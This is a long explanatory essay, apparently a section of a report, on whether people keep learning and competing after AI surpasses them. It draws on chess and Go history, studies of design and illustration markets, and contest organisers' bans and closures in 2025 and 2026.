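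Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs predicted that their games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's game idea. If people in other fields are equally overconfident, they may keep training for some time after AI has overtaken them, and then change their plans quickly.

Two-thirds of the amateurs, chosen at random, watched the AI design a game partway through the session. Buyers rated the games these amateurs made afterwards as more creative and polished, which fits the evidence from software contests that people learn from stronger rivals. The amateurs' pride in their work fell slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations (p = 0.05), but the amount they would pay for the chance to keep designing did not change significantly.

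That last result is encouraging, but the AI's success didn't reduce these producers' earnings. Each earned whatever a buyer would pay to have her game instead of a basic version, regardless of the quality of the AI's games. The experiment therefore shows how people react to seeing better work, but not how they react to losing a prize or customers to a rival.

Even without a prize, some people contribute less after seeing work they believe an AI made. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment by Nikolova and colleagues (2026) with 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans encouraging people to drink water and could then offer their own. About 26% of all participants offered one. Labelling the three slogans as an AI's work instead of a marketing professional's lowered the share who did by 3.4 percentage points.

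Seeing work labelled as AI-made can also make people more confident. PsyPost's *Artificial confidence* reports on seven experiments in which 6,801 people saw jokes, poems, drawings and other work labelled as coming from either an AI or another participant. People felt more creative after seeing the AI label. But the Cornell students lost confidence when a robot was visibly outscoring them. People may have a low opinion of AI until they see it beat them at the same task, and the game designers' predictions also suggest this.

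### Choosing whether to compete

Laboratory studies can include people who normally avoid contests, an advantage over the golf and TopCoder data, which cover only people who chose to compete. The invitation to the first robot experiment mentioned neither a contest nor prize money, so it gave them no reason to stay away.

Participants in the robot experiments could also decline to compete by stopping a round at any time. They rarely did, and only 2.7% of rounds ended within 20 seconds. But stopping saved them at most two minutes, while a student who gives up olympiad training may get back several hours a day.

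None of these experiments observed people deciding whether to learn a craft. Gill and Prowse chose sliders partly because the task requires no prior knowledge. That makes the score a clean measure of effort but leaves participants almost nothing to learn. The longest sessions lasted only about 90 minutes. To observe the decision to train, researchers could offer beginners a course lasting several months, tell a random half of them that AI systems will compete in the contest at the end, and record who enrols and who finishes.

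## Chess and Go after machines surpassed people

For nearly thirty years, people have taken up chess knowing that the best machine will always beat them. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in May 1997. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The two games therefore give us a long record of whether people still learn a skill after a machine has overtaken them, which a laboratory session can't provide.

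### How many people still play

FIDE, the international chess federation, rates people who play enough games in its events. OlimpBase, a chess history website, has collected the rating lists from 1971 to 2001. The later figures in the table come from Migla in *Rating analytics*, a column on FIDE's website, and from ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*.

| Date | Rated players | Active players |
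|---|---|---|
| July 1987 | 5,708 | – |
| July 1997 | 24,359 | – |
| October 2001 | 39,741 | – |
| December 2019 | 352,234 | 172,848 |
| June 2026 | – | 297,286 |

The list's growth did not visibly slow after Deep Blue's victory. The list grew by about 3,400 players in the year to July 1997, and by an average of about 3,600 a year over the next four years.

The long-run growth in FIDE-rated players exaggerates the rise in the number of people playing. FIDE has lowered its minimum rating since the 1980s, which let weaker players onto the list, and many people who used to have only a national rating now have an international one too. The English Chess Federation (2025) counted 12,814 players with a national grade in 2004/05 and 12,381 in 2011/12, a fall of 3%, while the number of active English players with a FIDE rating rose by 60%, from 615 to 985. So participation in English chess held roughly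 steady as programs that could beat the world champion became cheap.

The number of chess grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, rose from 576 in July 1997 to 770 in October 2001. ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* gives a later total of 1,730 to 1,800. But players keep the title for life, and only about 700 to 1,000 of them were still active.

Chess.com reported 14.9 million new accounts and 9.7 million daily users for the first quarter of 2026 in *The Board Report* (2026). These figures show that a game can keep many players after machines become unbeatable at it. They don't show that engines (chess-playing programs) attracted anyone, because one person can open several accounts, and streaming and the pandemic also brought people to the game.

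Participation is also a poor guide to how many top experts a country has. Migla notes that China ranked third among chess federations with only 658 active rated players, while Spain had 15,461. Some Chinese players probably competed only in unrated events at home. Still, a country that selects a few people and trains them intensively may not need a large pool of players. If the same is true in other fields, a large fall in contest entries could cause a proportionally smaller fall in the number of experts.

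Go players are harder to count than chess players because no world body keeps one rating list covering the professionals of Korea, China and Japan, where most of the strongest players live. Each country's professional associations admit only a few new professionals a year, mostly through qualifying tournaments. As with the number of contestants at the programming olympiad, that number can stay steady while fewer children train, so enrolment at Go schools would be a better sign of discouragement. Even falling enrolment would be hard to blame on AlphaGo, because Go was losing players in Japan decades earlier and all three countries now have fewer children.

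Korean sponsors still pay for Go events, including some that feature machines. In July 2026 a textbook publisher and a newspaper staged three games between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Shin started with two extra stones on the board as a handicap. He lost the first game and won the other two (Kwon, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수*). According to *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (Jeong, 2026), he had spent more than a month preparing his strategy for the second game. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a handicap restores the incentive to work. Shin's preparation fits that prediction, although a publicised match against a famous program gives a player other reasons to prepare.

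### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, aged 36. In Yeon's (2026) interview for the Korean newspaper Financial News, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, he called himself the first person to lose his job to AI. No program had taken his place in tournaments or won his prize money, but he had wanted to advance the game and inspire others by showing them the way. He felt he could no longer do that when every player had to follow AI. He had learned Go as an art without right answers, whereas players now study with what he called an answer sheet. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* adds that he could no longer enjoy playing.

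Lee's account matters for the reward link because organisers could not have protected the reward he lost. They can preserve the prize by banning machines, but they can't make a person the source of the game's best ideas again. Tsimerman has a similar worry about mathematicians who enjoy solving problems.

But Lee is only one player, and he was past the age at which most top Go players are strongest. He also thinks AI has made others better. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he compared the gap in skill between himself and Shin to the gap between heaven and earth, and said Go had shown how quickly people improve by studying AI. Shin was a teenager when AlphaGo won.

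### Better moves and newer ones

Records of professional games support Lee on that point. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. The quality of the professional's move was

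100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimated a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the player's, the player's move scored 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 scored 50, and one with its first at move 20 scored 40.

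The quality of professional Go moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been slowly declining, as one would expect when the stock of recorded games keeps growing, but it also jumped. Moves that followed a known sequence improved by an average of 0.60 points, and moves that broke with one improved by 1.11. As a result, the gap in quality between familiar moves and new ones shrank from about 0.61 points before AI to about 0.09 afterwards.

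Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points a move adds about 18 percentage points to a player's chance of beating an opponent who hasn't improved.

Several checks suggest that memorising the programs' moves does not fully explain this improvement. Quality rose in much the same way among the roughly 60% of professionals' moves that did not match KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21. Finally, it rose for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

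Part of the increase may come from using KataGo to score the moves. Professionals who study with such programs may learn to favor the same moves, and KataGo would score those moves highly even when they are no better than the alternatives. Most of the moves it favors are good, though, because it plays far better than any person.

Like the golf and TopCoder studies, this one measures people who are still competing, so the average does not fall when Lee leaves or when a child never takes up the game.

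Lee's remark about the answer sheet suggests that players now all play alike. The novelty result counts against the strongest version of that complaint, because an opening that everyone copied would be new only in the first game. But the measure depends on the exact order of moves, so two players could use the same few AI patterns in different orders and both count as original.

Chess players can memorise openings with an engine too. ChessBase's *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FIDE approved a separate rating system for Chess960, a version of chess in which the starting arrangement of the pieces is chosen at random from 960 before play, so memorised openings are of little use.

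### Chess computers as training partners

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied a much earlier generation of machines, using more than 500,000 tournament games by about 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players mostly could not until about 1989, partly because of a Western trade embargo on electronics. Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in a similar unexposed group.

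Access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. That gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The estimate averages over all players in a region, including those who never used a chess computer, so the effect on those who trained with one was probably larger. Ratings in the two regions followed similar trends before 1977, diverged while only Western players had the machines, and converged after 1989.

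Practising against computers helped only players weaker than the best computer on sale, because a machine had to be able to beat them to be worth practising against. A rival's superior strength is discouraging in a tournament, but it made a computer useful for practice at home. Players in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find, gained the most.

The collapse of the Soviet Union disrupted chess careers in the same years and may explain part of the convergence. Gaessler and Piezunka's best answer is that the pattern also held when they compared players in the same region and year who were weaker than the computers with those who were stronger. Their other checks are weaker. For example, early computers were better practice for playing White, and Western players did improve more with White, but the difference could be due to chance.

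Players with access to the machines also entered fewer tournaments, probably because they no longer needed tournaments for practice. Contest entries can therefore fall while skill rises.

Chess computer owners also benefited less when a human opponent blundered. Computers seldom made the mistakes that tired people make, so their owners got little practice at exploiting them. Exploiting a blunder is the closest thing in these data to catching an error in someone else's work. Practice against a reliable machine may improve a person's own moves without making her any better at noticing other people's mistakes.

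### Would the same protections work elsewhere?

In chess, AI left the rewards for training mostly intact and made training cheaper. Organisers treat using an engine during a game as cheating, so people still win the prizes. Anyone with a phone can also learn from an engine stronger than the world champion.

Audiences still want to watch people play. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) covered the contest for the human title in November 2026, nearly three decades after Deep Blue. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes a broadcast with expert commentators, an AI move predictor and estimates of each player's chance of winning. The engine probably adds suspense, since viewers can see a blunder before the player notices it.

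But audience money reaches few players. Those at the top earn large sums from events, while most still depend on government or private support and on giving lessons, according to ChessBase's *The Chess World in 2026*. Audiences help explain why there is still a world champion for children to admire, but most of the nearly 300,000 people who play rated chess presumably do it because they like it.

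Chess players' earnings are also easier to protect from AI than those of programmers, designers or mathematicians, because hardly anyone outside the game needs good chess moves. Banning engines from tournaments therefore protects nearly everything a player can earn. Some programming contests ban AI too, but employers want working software and have no reason to ban AI from producing it.

Audience demand helps programmers least, because nobody pays more for an accounting program because a person worked hard to write it. Some buyers of design care who made it. A couple might want a person to draw their wedding portrait, but a firm that needs a picture for a leaflet usually doesn't care who drew it.

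Mathematics is a mixed case. An engineer who uses a theorem only needs it to be true, so a computer-checked proof from an AI is enough. Mathematicians also want to know why it is true, and universities pay them to teach as well as to prove theorems. If an AI produces a proof that nobody understands, people still have the work of understanding it, as long as someone pays them to do so.

People in chess, Go and programming can all learn from an AI stronger than they are, but programmers have less need to. A chess player who studies with an engine has to compete without it, so she must learn what it shows her. The ban on engines therefore encourages learning as well as keeping competition fair. A junior programmer can use AI all day, and her employer probably wants her to. A programming contest that excludes AI could also encourage learning, but only for people who still have a reason to enter.

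### Can a strong player check an engine?

Getting better at chess doesn't necessarily make people better at judging a machine that is stronger than they are. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in conventional tournaments, "centaur" tournaments (where people play with an engine's help) and engine tournaments. They found that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive capabilities obsolete. A grandmaster's strength helps against other people, but it may help little when everyone has an engine that plays better than any grandmaster.

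The Go data suggest why checking AI's work would be hard. A professional who objected whenever KataGo chose a move she wouldn't have played would object to about 60% of its moves, and she would usually be wrong.

A more selective checker would still raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine makes a mistake in 1% of its moves, and that she spots 90% of the mistakes but also flags 10% of the sound moves. In 1,000 moves she would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. To tell them apart, she would have to consult another engine or see how the game turned out.

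AlphaGo's games against Lee show the problem. Commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but professionals now admire it. In the last game, AlphaGo seemed to make a mistake early on but recovered and won. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called it "quite a big mistake" in DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*.

Some moves are much easier to check than others. If an engine finds a forced checkmate in four moves, a competent club player can go through the possible replies and confirm it, even if she would never have found it herself. If the engine gives up a piece for an advantage that appears forty moves later, a grandmaster may be unable to confirm the move and have to rely on the engine.

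People can also expose a stronger machine's weaknesses with another machine's help. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling a group of its stones, a threat that a human opponent would probably have noticed. Professionals had studied with such programs for years without finding this weakness. Researchers found it by training another program to beat KataGo. After studying that program's games, Pelrine could use the method without a computer's help.

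## Design contests and image markets after AI entered

Commercial design is a harder test than chess of whether people keep competing, because chess organisers can protect players' prizes by banning engines, but nobody can stop a client from using AI to make a logo.

### Logo designers who could move to harder work

Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), in *Threatened by AI*, studied designers on a crowdsourcing platform that introduced an AI system for simple logos. Clients there hold contests with a cash award for the best logo, and they usually offer more when their requirements are more complex. Once the AI arrived, a client could either use it or hold a contest among people, so designers never competed against it within a contest. The AI took a significant share of the simpler work, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers’ Jobs* (2022).

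Some designers who had mostly entered the simple, lower-tier contests left the platform, and less experienced designers were more likely to leave. Others kept entering the same contests. Designers who had already worked on complex logos, or on things other than logos, shifted from simple contests towards complex ones.

The response also depended on a designer's past success. Lysyakov and Viswanathan found that unsuccessful designers entered 13% to 15% more contests, but the emotional content and complexity of their designs did not change. Successful designers submitted 30% to 60% more designs within each contest, and the emotional content of their work rose by 9.8% and its complexity by 17.1%. The study uses these two features to measure quality because earlier research found that they affect how people judge a design's look.

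Most designers entered more contests with work of the same standard, which gave them more chances to win. The study's lower tier had 477 unsuccessful designers and 119 successful ones, so only about one in five belonged to the group that improved.

Still, the designers who stayed show little sign of a discouragement effect. Both groups submitted more work than before. The successful designers probably also got more practice, since each additional submission meant drawing another logo.

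However, the AI could make only simple logos, so capable designers could avoid competing with it by moving up a tier to more complex work. Image generators released since then can do much more, and a designer who makes that move today may face AI competition there too. The result is therefore good evidence about what people do when AI takes the easiest part of a field, but weak evidence about cases where AI takes most of the field.

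The study also covers only designers who were active both before and after the AI's launch. Those who moved up to complex logos had already had the chance to learn on simple ones. A student who joined a year later would have found fewer simple contests to learn from.

### How much less illustrators post

Pixiv, a Japanese website where people share drawings in the style of anime and manga, offers a much larger sample. It is also a judged market, although creators compete for viewers instead of a fixed prize. Some viewers then pay for subscriptions, commissions or books. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, AI generated 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv, but only 4% of new comics. The generator could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

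Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference for a difference-in-differences analysis in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* In an invented example, illustrators post 100 pictures a month before the launch and 81 afterwards, while comic artists go from 100 to 90. Something other than AI, such as the time of year, may have reduced both. If illustrators' output would also have fallen to 90 without AI, then AI explains only the drop from 90 to 81, which is 10%.

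The method works only if the two groups' uploads would have moved together without AI. They did so in the eight months before the launch, which makes the assumption plausible. If AI also discouraged comic artists, the comparison would miss that part of its effect.

Kim and colleagues estimate a fall of 10.1% over the six months from the launch among people who were already posting before October 2022. Fewer than 0.5% of these people switched to making mostly AI images, so most of the AI competition came from new accounts.

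| Illustrators | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Commercial | −14.3% |
| Non-commercial | −9.4% |
| Top 1% by earlier posting rate | about −15% |
| Between the median and the top 1% | about −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half | about +7% |

Commercial illustrators, those who linked most of their posts to sites where they sold something, had a larger drop than the others. This suggests that money matters, although the difference is only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Earlier studies found drops of 21% to 38%, and Kim and colleagues attribute these figures partly to those studies' focus on popular and prolific creators.

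The rise in the bottom half is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that less experienced illustrators may have used AI for sketches or details, which would not appear in the data. If so, they may have posted more pictures while drawing less of each one. The ranking also measures how often people posted rather than how well they drew, so someone who posts once a month could be a beginner or an expert with a full-time job.

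Viewers' attention fell more than uploads did. Bookmarks per illustration dropped by about 30% relative to comics, while output fell by only a tenth. Bookmarks encourage illustrators and help them find paying customers, so the smaller fall in output suggests that many people draw for other reasons too. The bookmark estimate is less secure than the upload estimate because illustrations and comics had already diverged around August 2022, when a very large comics fair took place.

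AI images were much more common for some subjects than for others. Kim and colleagues measured this for each franchise, such as Pokémon, by dividing the monthly number of AI illustrations posted after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations posted before it. Their estimates imply that a franchise with a ratio of 0.5 would lose a further 45% of bookmarks per post, but only 7% of uploads, compared with a franchise that had no AI images. The bookmark result is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the upload result is less certain (p = 0.075).

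Like the logo designers, illustrators tried to move to work less affected by AI. Creators attach tags to their pictures so that people can find them. The 15% of illustrators whose tags overlapped most with those on AI images reduced their use of the most affected tags from about 20% to 18%. Those who worked on the most affected franchises began to draw characters from more franchises. These adjustments are small, and an AI that can draw one popular character can usually draw another.

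### Are the people who leave beginners?

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists pay to use. In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. For copyright reasons, the platform still refused AI images that showed real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a separate market and compared ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with brand names, such as "Starbucks".

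After AI images arrived, the number of active sellers rose by 88% relative to the branded markets, while the number selling non-AI images fell by about 23%. Total sales rose by 39% according to the paper, or by about 48% if its estimate is converted the same way as the seller figure. Sales of non-AI images fell by roughly a third.

As with the surge of research proposals, having more sellers does not necessarily mean that more people are learning the craft. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) shows that contests on Kaggle and the freelancing site Freelancer also became more crowded after ChatGPT appeared.

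The number of sellers of non-AI images had already fallen by about 16% in the six months after the announcement, when the platform still had few AI images. Expecting competition may therefore be enough to make people quit, as in the earlier example of a student who fears that her skill will stop paying.

Goldberg and Lam conclude that the weaker artists left. Goldberg told Stanford GSB, his own business school, "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," and said this is what one usually hopes competition will do. He is probably right about buyers this year, but the effect on the supply of experts in ten years depends on why the artists who left were weaker.

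Suppose a market has 80 experienced artists whose work scores 60 on average and 20 others whose work scores 40. The overall average is 56, and it rises to 60 if the 20 leave. It rises by the same amount whether those 20 were veterans who had stopped getting better or students who would have scored 70 in a few years. The average therefore doesn't show whether the market has lost no future experts, as with the veterans, or possibly most of them, as with the students.

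The evidence that weaker artists left is thin. Goldberg and Lam infer it from the average quality of non-AI images, not from following individual sellers. They measure quality with a program trained on sales from before the policy to predict from an image whether it will sell. The average score of non-AI images rose by 0.12 points, from a base of about 49. This small rise is statistically significant, but it could also have come from sellers who stayed and uploaded only their best work, or improved their work as the successful logo designers did.

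The 23% fall is in the number of people who upload non-AI images in a market in a given month. It therefore includes people who switched to AI or now upload less often, as well as any who quit. An illustrator who switched may still be developing her eye for a good picture, even if she no longer practises drawing.

Among these studies, the logo data come closest to showing that beginners leave, since less experienced designers were more likely to go. But a designer who is new to a platform may have worked elsewhere for years. The evidence from Pixiv's bottom half suggests the opposite, though it is also unclear how many people in that group are beginners. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how long each person had practised before AI arrived and how quickly they had been improving. They would also need to compare departures with those before AI, because many beginners have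 always given up.

In markets where most images showed people, the number of non-AI sellers fell by about 20%, compared with 24% in other markets. The platform requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears in a picture. Photographers can get one from their models, but the requirement is awkward for people who generate faces. Small, specialised markets were more exposed, and production in some of them shifted almost entirely to AI. If beginners make their first sales in subjects that few others cover, the shift would hurt them more than the averages suggest.

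### Does banning AI art keep people active?

In early 2023, two Chinese art platforms took opposite positions on AI-generated images. Graffiti Kingdom banned them on 22 February, and on 6 March Lofter opened a tool that let users generate profile pictures from a written description. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) found in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that creators became less active on Lofter and more active on Graffiti Kingdom.

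They compared people at the same stage of membership. For example, they compared the activity of people who had joined Lofter eight months before the tool's launch with that of slightly earlier members eight months after joining. The table, from Huang and colleagues' online appendix, shows the change in the share of creators who uploaded at least one work in a month.

| Month after the decision | Lofter (launched an AI tool) | Graffiti Kingdom (banned AI art) |
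|---|---|---|
| First | −2.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Second | −6.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Third | −6.6 points | +0.9 points |

Comparing people who joined at different times cannot rule out a change across the whole art world in early 2023. But a general decline in interest, or a general fear of AI, would not easily explain why activity fell on one platform and rose on the other in the same weeks.

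The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. The estimated fall in the number of works uploaded to Lofter in the third month is about 16% by the main method and 44% by an alternative. For Graffiti Kingdom, the estimated gain in the first month is about 2% by the main method and 19% by the alternative. Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, reports that this gain lasted about two months, whereas a longer analysis in the appendix finds a gain of 2% to 3% in each of six months.

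Creators on Lofter seem to have treated the tool's launch as information about how the platform would value them in future. Competition from the tool's output can't explain their reaction, because the company restricted the tool to profile pictures the day after launching it and took it offline the day after that, yet activity was still lower six months later. Only 7% of the complaints that Fu's team analysed were about how the tool worked. The others expressed wider worries, such as being replaced, the poor quality of AI art and copyright infringement.

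A ban can therefore help keep existing members active, but the gain on Graffiti Kingdom was small, and some of it may have come from other platforms. On Lofter, the people who cut back most included those who posted on several sites. Such people can respond to a ban by moving their work to the site that has one, which would increase activity on Graffiti Kingdom without adding any practice overall.

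The ban also doesn't stop a games company from using AI instead of hiring one of the site's illustrators. The analysis covers only people who had joined at least several months before the decision, so it can't show whether the ban attracted beginners.

### Posting less and losing skill

People sometimes withhold their work from AI developers even when they have not lost to AI. Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs in August 2020 and allowed companies to train AI on it. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers who had pictures in the dataset with those who did not. Photographers with pictures in the dataset were more likely to leave Unsplash, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month.

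That is four times the fall on Pixiv, but the photographers in the dataset seem to have been objecting to the use of their work, or to giving it away, rather than responding to competition from AI. In 2020 no widely available program could produce convincing photographs on request, and all of these photographers faced the same competition whether or not their pictures were in the dataset. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* (2026) reports that those in the dataset were three times as likely to join the site's paid service, whose licence forbids AI training. It also notes that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. The reaction grew stronger after August 2022, when image generators became widely known, so fear of competition may have added to it later.

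Peukert and colleagues also looked at what the same people posted on Instagram and found no matching change. If the photographers had stopped taking photos, their Instagram posts should have fallen too. An analyst with only the Unsplash data could have mistaken the drop there for a collapse in photography.

The same caution applies to the other platforms. The people who cut back most were the most prolific illustrators on Pixiv, the most popular creators on Lofter, and the professionals on Unsplash. They have the most work for an AI company to copy and the most customers to lose, and they are unlikely to have lost their skills. In the logo contests and the stock-image market, by contrast, there are signs that weaker artists left. This may be because established artists use free platforms partly to advertise, which they can do elsewhere, while weak sellers in a paid market have little reason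 to stay once their pictures stop selling.

Even if every missing upload were a picture that nobody drew, most illustrators would lose only a modest amount of practice. The average illustrator in the Pixiv data posted 1.56 pictures a month, so a 10% fall is about two pictures a year. An illustrator at the threshold of the top 1% posted about 12 a month. After a 15% fall, she would post about 22 fewer pictures a year but still more than 120.

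Upload counts can also miss a loss of skill, because an illustrator who lets AI do her sketches may post as often as before while her own sketching gets worse. They also leave out the exercises that people draw and throw away, which may be where beginners learn most. A better test would have the same artists draw a set subject without AI every year, and have judges rate the drawings without knowing their dates.

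The largest potential loss is among people who never start drawing. In the six months after NovelAI's launch, Kim and colleagues counted 109,495 new illustrators on Pixiv who did not mainly post AI images and 23,145 who did. More than four in five newcomers therefore still presented their work as their own drawing. Determining whether fewer people than usual took up drawing would require the figure for the same months a year earlier and a way to distinguish beginners from experienced artists opening new accounts.

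## Programming, security, mathematics and game-making contests in 2025 and 2026

Student and hobby contests are a better place than art websites to look for a drop in the number of beginners, because many of these contests are meant for beginners. AI also beats the best people in several of the fields they cover, so if having no chance of beating AI discourages newcomers, the first signs could be appearing now. So far, the clearest changes have come from organisers. Some have closed their contests, others have banned AI or limited entries, and one large Japanese contest allowed every tool and redesigned its problem.

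### How well AI does

AtCoder runs algorithm contests, in which a program either solves the problem or doesn't, and heuristic contests, in which the problems have no known best answer and contestants keep improving a program to raise its score. An OpenAI system came second in the ten-hour 2025 heuristic final after a programmer known as Psyho overtook it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, later entered an agent that beat all 804 human participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. In the 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder. Borys Minaiev, who works on these models at OpenAI, said the models could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

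Progress at the International Olympiad in Informatics was just as fast. OpenAI's system performed like an average contestant in 2024 and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants in 2025. In 2026, the system that Ginsburg describes outscored everyone under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. A student who began training in 2024 could have seen AI go from an average score to the top score before she was ready to compete.

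In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won the Cup before.

People did better in a security contest in November 2025. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, gave the same 36 challenges to teams with AI and teams without it. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times as fast, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges didn't use AI. The best AI-assisted team solved 32. AI has improved a great deal in the year since, so that lead may already be gone.

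### Contests that closed

The Australian STEM Videogame Challenge is closing after 12 years. Schoolchildren entered alone or in groups of up to four, and made a game on a set theme along with a design document and a trailer. *Student Game Development Competition Shut Down Because Kids Kept Submitting AI Slop* (Parrish, 2026) quotes Cathy Zemaitis of ACER, which runs the challenge, as saying generative AI had made it "harder to judge what students made themselves". A parent wrote on Reddit that their teenage son and his friends had entered for several years, meeting regularly to plan their games, and that the contest had given the group confidence and a shared goal outside school.

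The Atari Homebrew Awards, for amateur games written for old Atari machines, will not take place this season. *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (McFerran, 2026) reprints a forum post by the organiser, James, who hosts the show ZeroPage Homebrew. In it he explains that developers can now make a whole game without writing any code. Some were releasing several games a week.

 

James wanted to reward only games that people had coded themselves, but found no workable rule. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) lists the options he rejected. Excluding every trace of AI would have shut out talented programmers who may have used it only for repetitive work such as data entry. Admitting everything would have made games built in a few days compete with games that took months. Limiting AI's share of the work would have required him to measure that share. In *Atari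 Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games*, Gach (2026) adds that developers might not be honest about their use of AI, and that detection software can wrongly flag people who didn't use it.

Canada had already dropped its take-home olympiad test because of concerns about cheating. By contrast, Bradford reports that students' results at supervised olympiads have hardly changed.

These organisers stopped because they could no longer tell who had done the work, and none of them blamed a shortage of entrants. This differs from the discouragement effect, since the Australian teenagers were apparently still keen when the adults withdrew the contest. Some of the teenagers will carry on making games, but they have lost the deadline, the theme and the audience that brought them together.

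Many contests also depend on volunteers. Bradford points out that former olympiad students run many of the best mathematics contests, and has found AI much worse at writing good olympiad problems than at solving them. If fewer students compete now, there may be fewer people to run contests for the next generation.

### Banning AI

Bans on AI are easiest to enforce when contestants are all in one room. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams of three, the organizers give each team one computer and forbid contestants to bring their own devices. This protects the human ranking, much as the ban on engines does in chess.

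Limits on AI use are harder to enforce in online contests. In 2024 The Decoder reported that Codeforces, a large competitive programming website, had restricted AI in its contests, but that the rule might be difficult to enforce. AtCoder has had to extend its own ban several times.

| Date | AtCoder's policy on generative AI |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Stricter ban in beginner and intermediate algorithm contests |
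| October 2025 | Ban extended to the hardest algorithm contests |
| August 2026 | Ban in short heuristic contests, with exceptions for translation and some code completion |
| Planned | Separate human-only and with-AI divisions in long heuristic contests |

AtCoder explained in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) that AI had not yet affected ratings much, but that many users were unhappy and enjoyed competing much less. For people who compete mainly for fun, less enjoyment means less reward, even if their rank stays the same.

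At that time AtCoder exempted its hardest contests from the ban because it planned to give them only problems that AI couldn't solve, but that plan lasted less than a year. AtCoder first ended an exemption for the upper division of its intermediate contests, once AI could solve many of the easier problems, as *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1* explains. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) then extended the ban to the hardest contests. The creative tasks that Qiu and colleagues recommend could fail in the same way.

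Heuristic contests kept looser rules for longer. Contestants could ask AI for ideas and code, but could not have it automatically improve a program by running it repeatedly. By July 2026, some ordinary chat services were doing this on their own in response to a standard prompt, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). Contestants could therefore break the rule unintentionally.

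AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two reasons for the ban that followed. Contestants' own reasoning and experiments were having less effect on their results, and those who paid for more expensive AI plans could get better models and more attempts. The second reason matters for beginners, because a teenager with a free account could lose to a less skilled programmer who pays for a better plan.

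AtCoder doesn't want to keep tightening the rules indefinitely. It expects that people will rarely write large amounts of code without AI, and is considering an official AI service with the same spending limit for every contestant. This would stop contestants from gaining an advantage by spending more, but a strong enough AI could still make their own skill irrelevant.

The human-only division has the same weakness as the separate league in Lazear and Rosen's model, because it is hard to check who belongs in it when contestants work at home.

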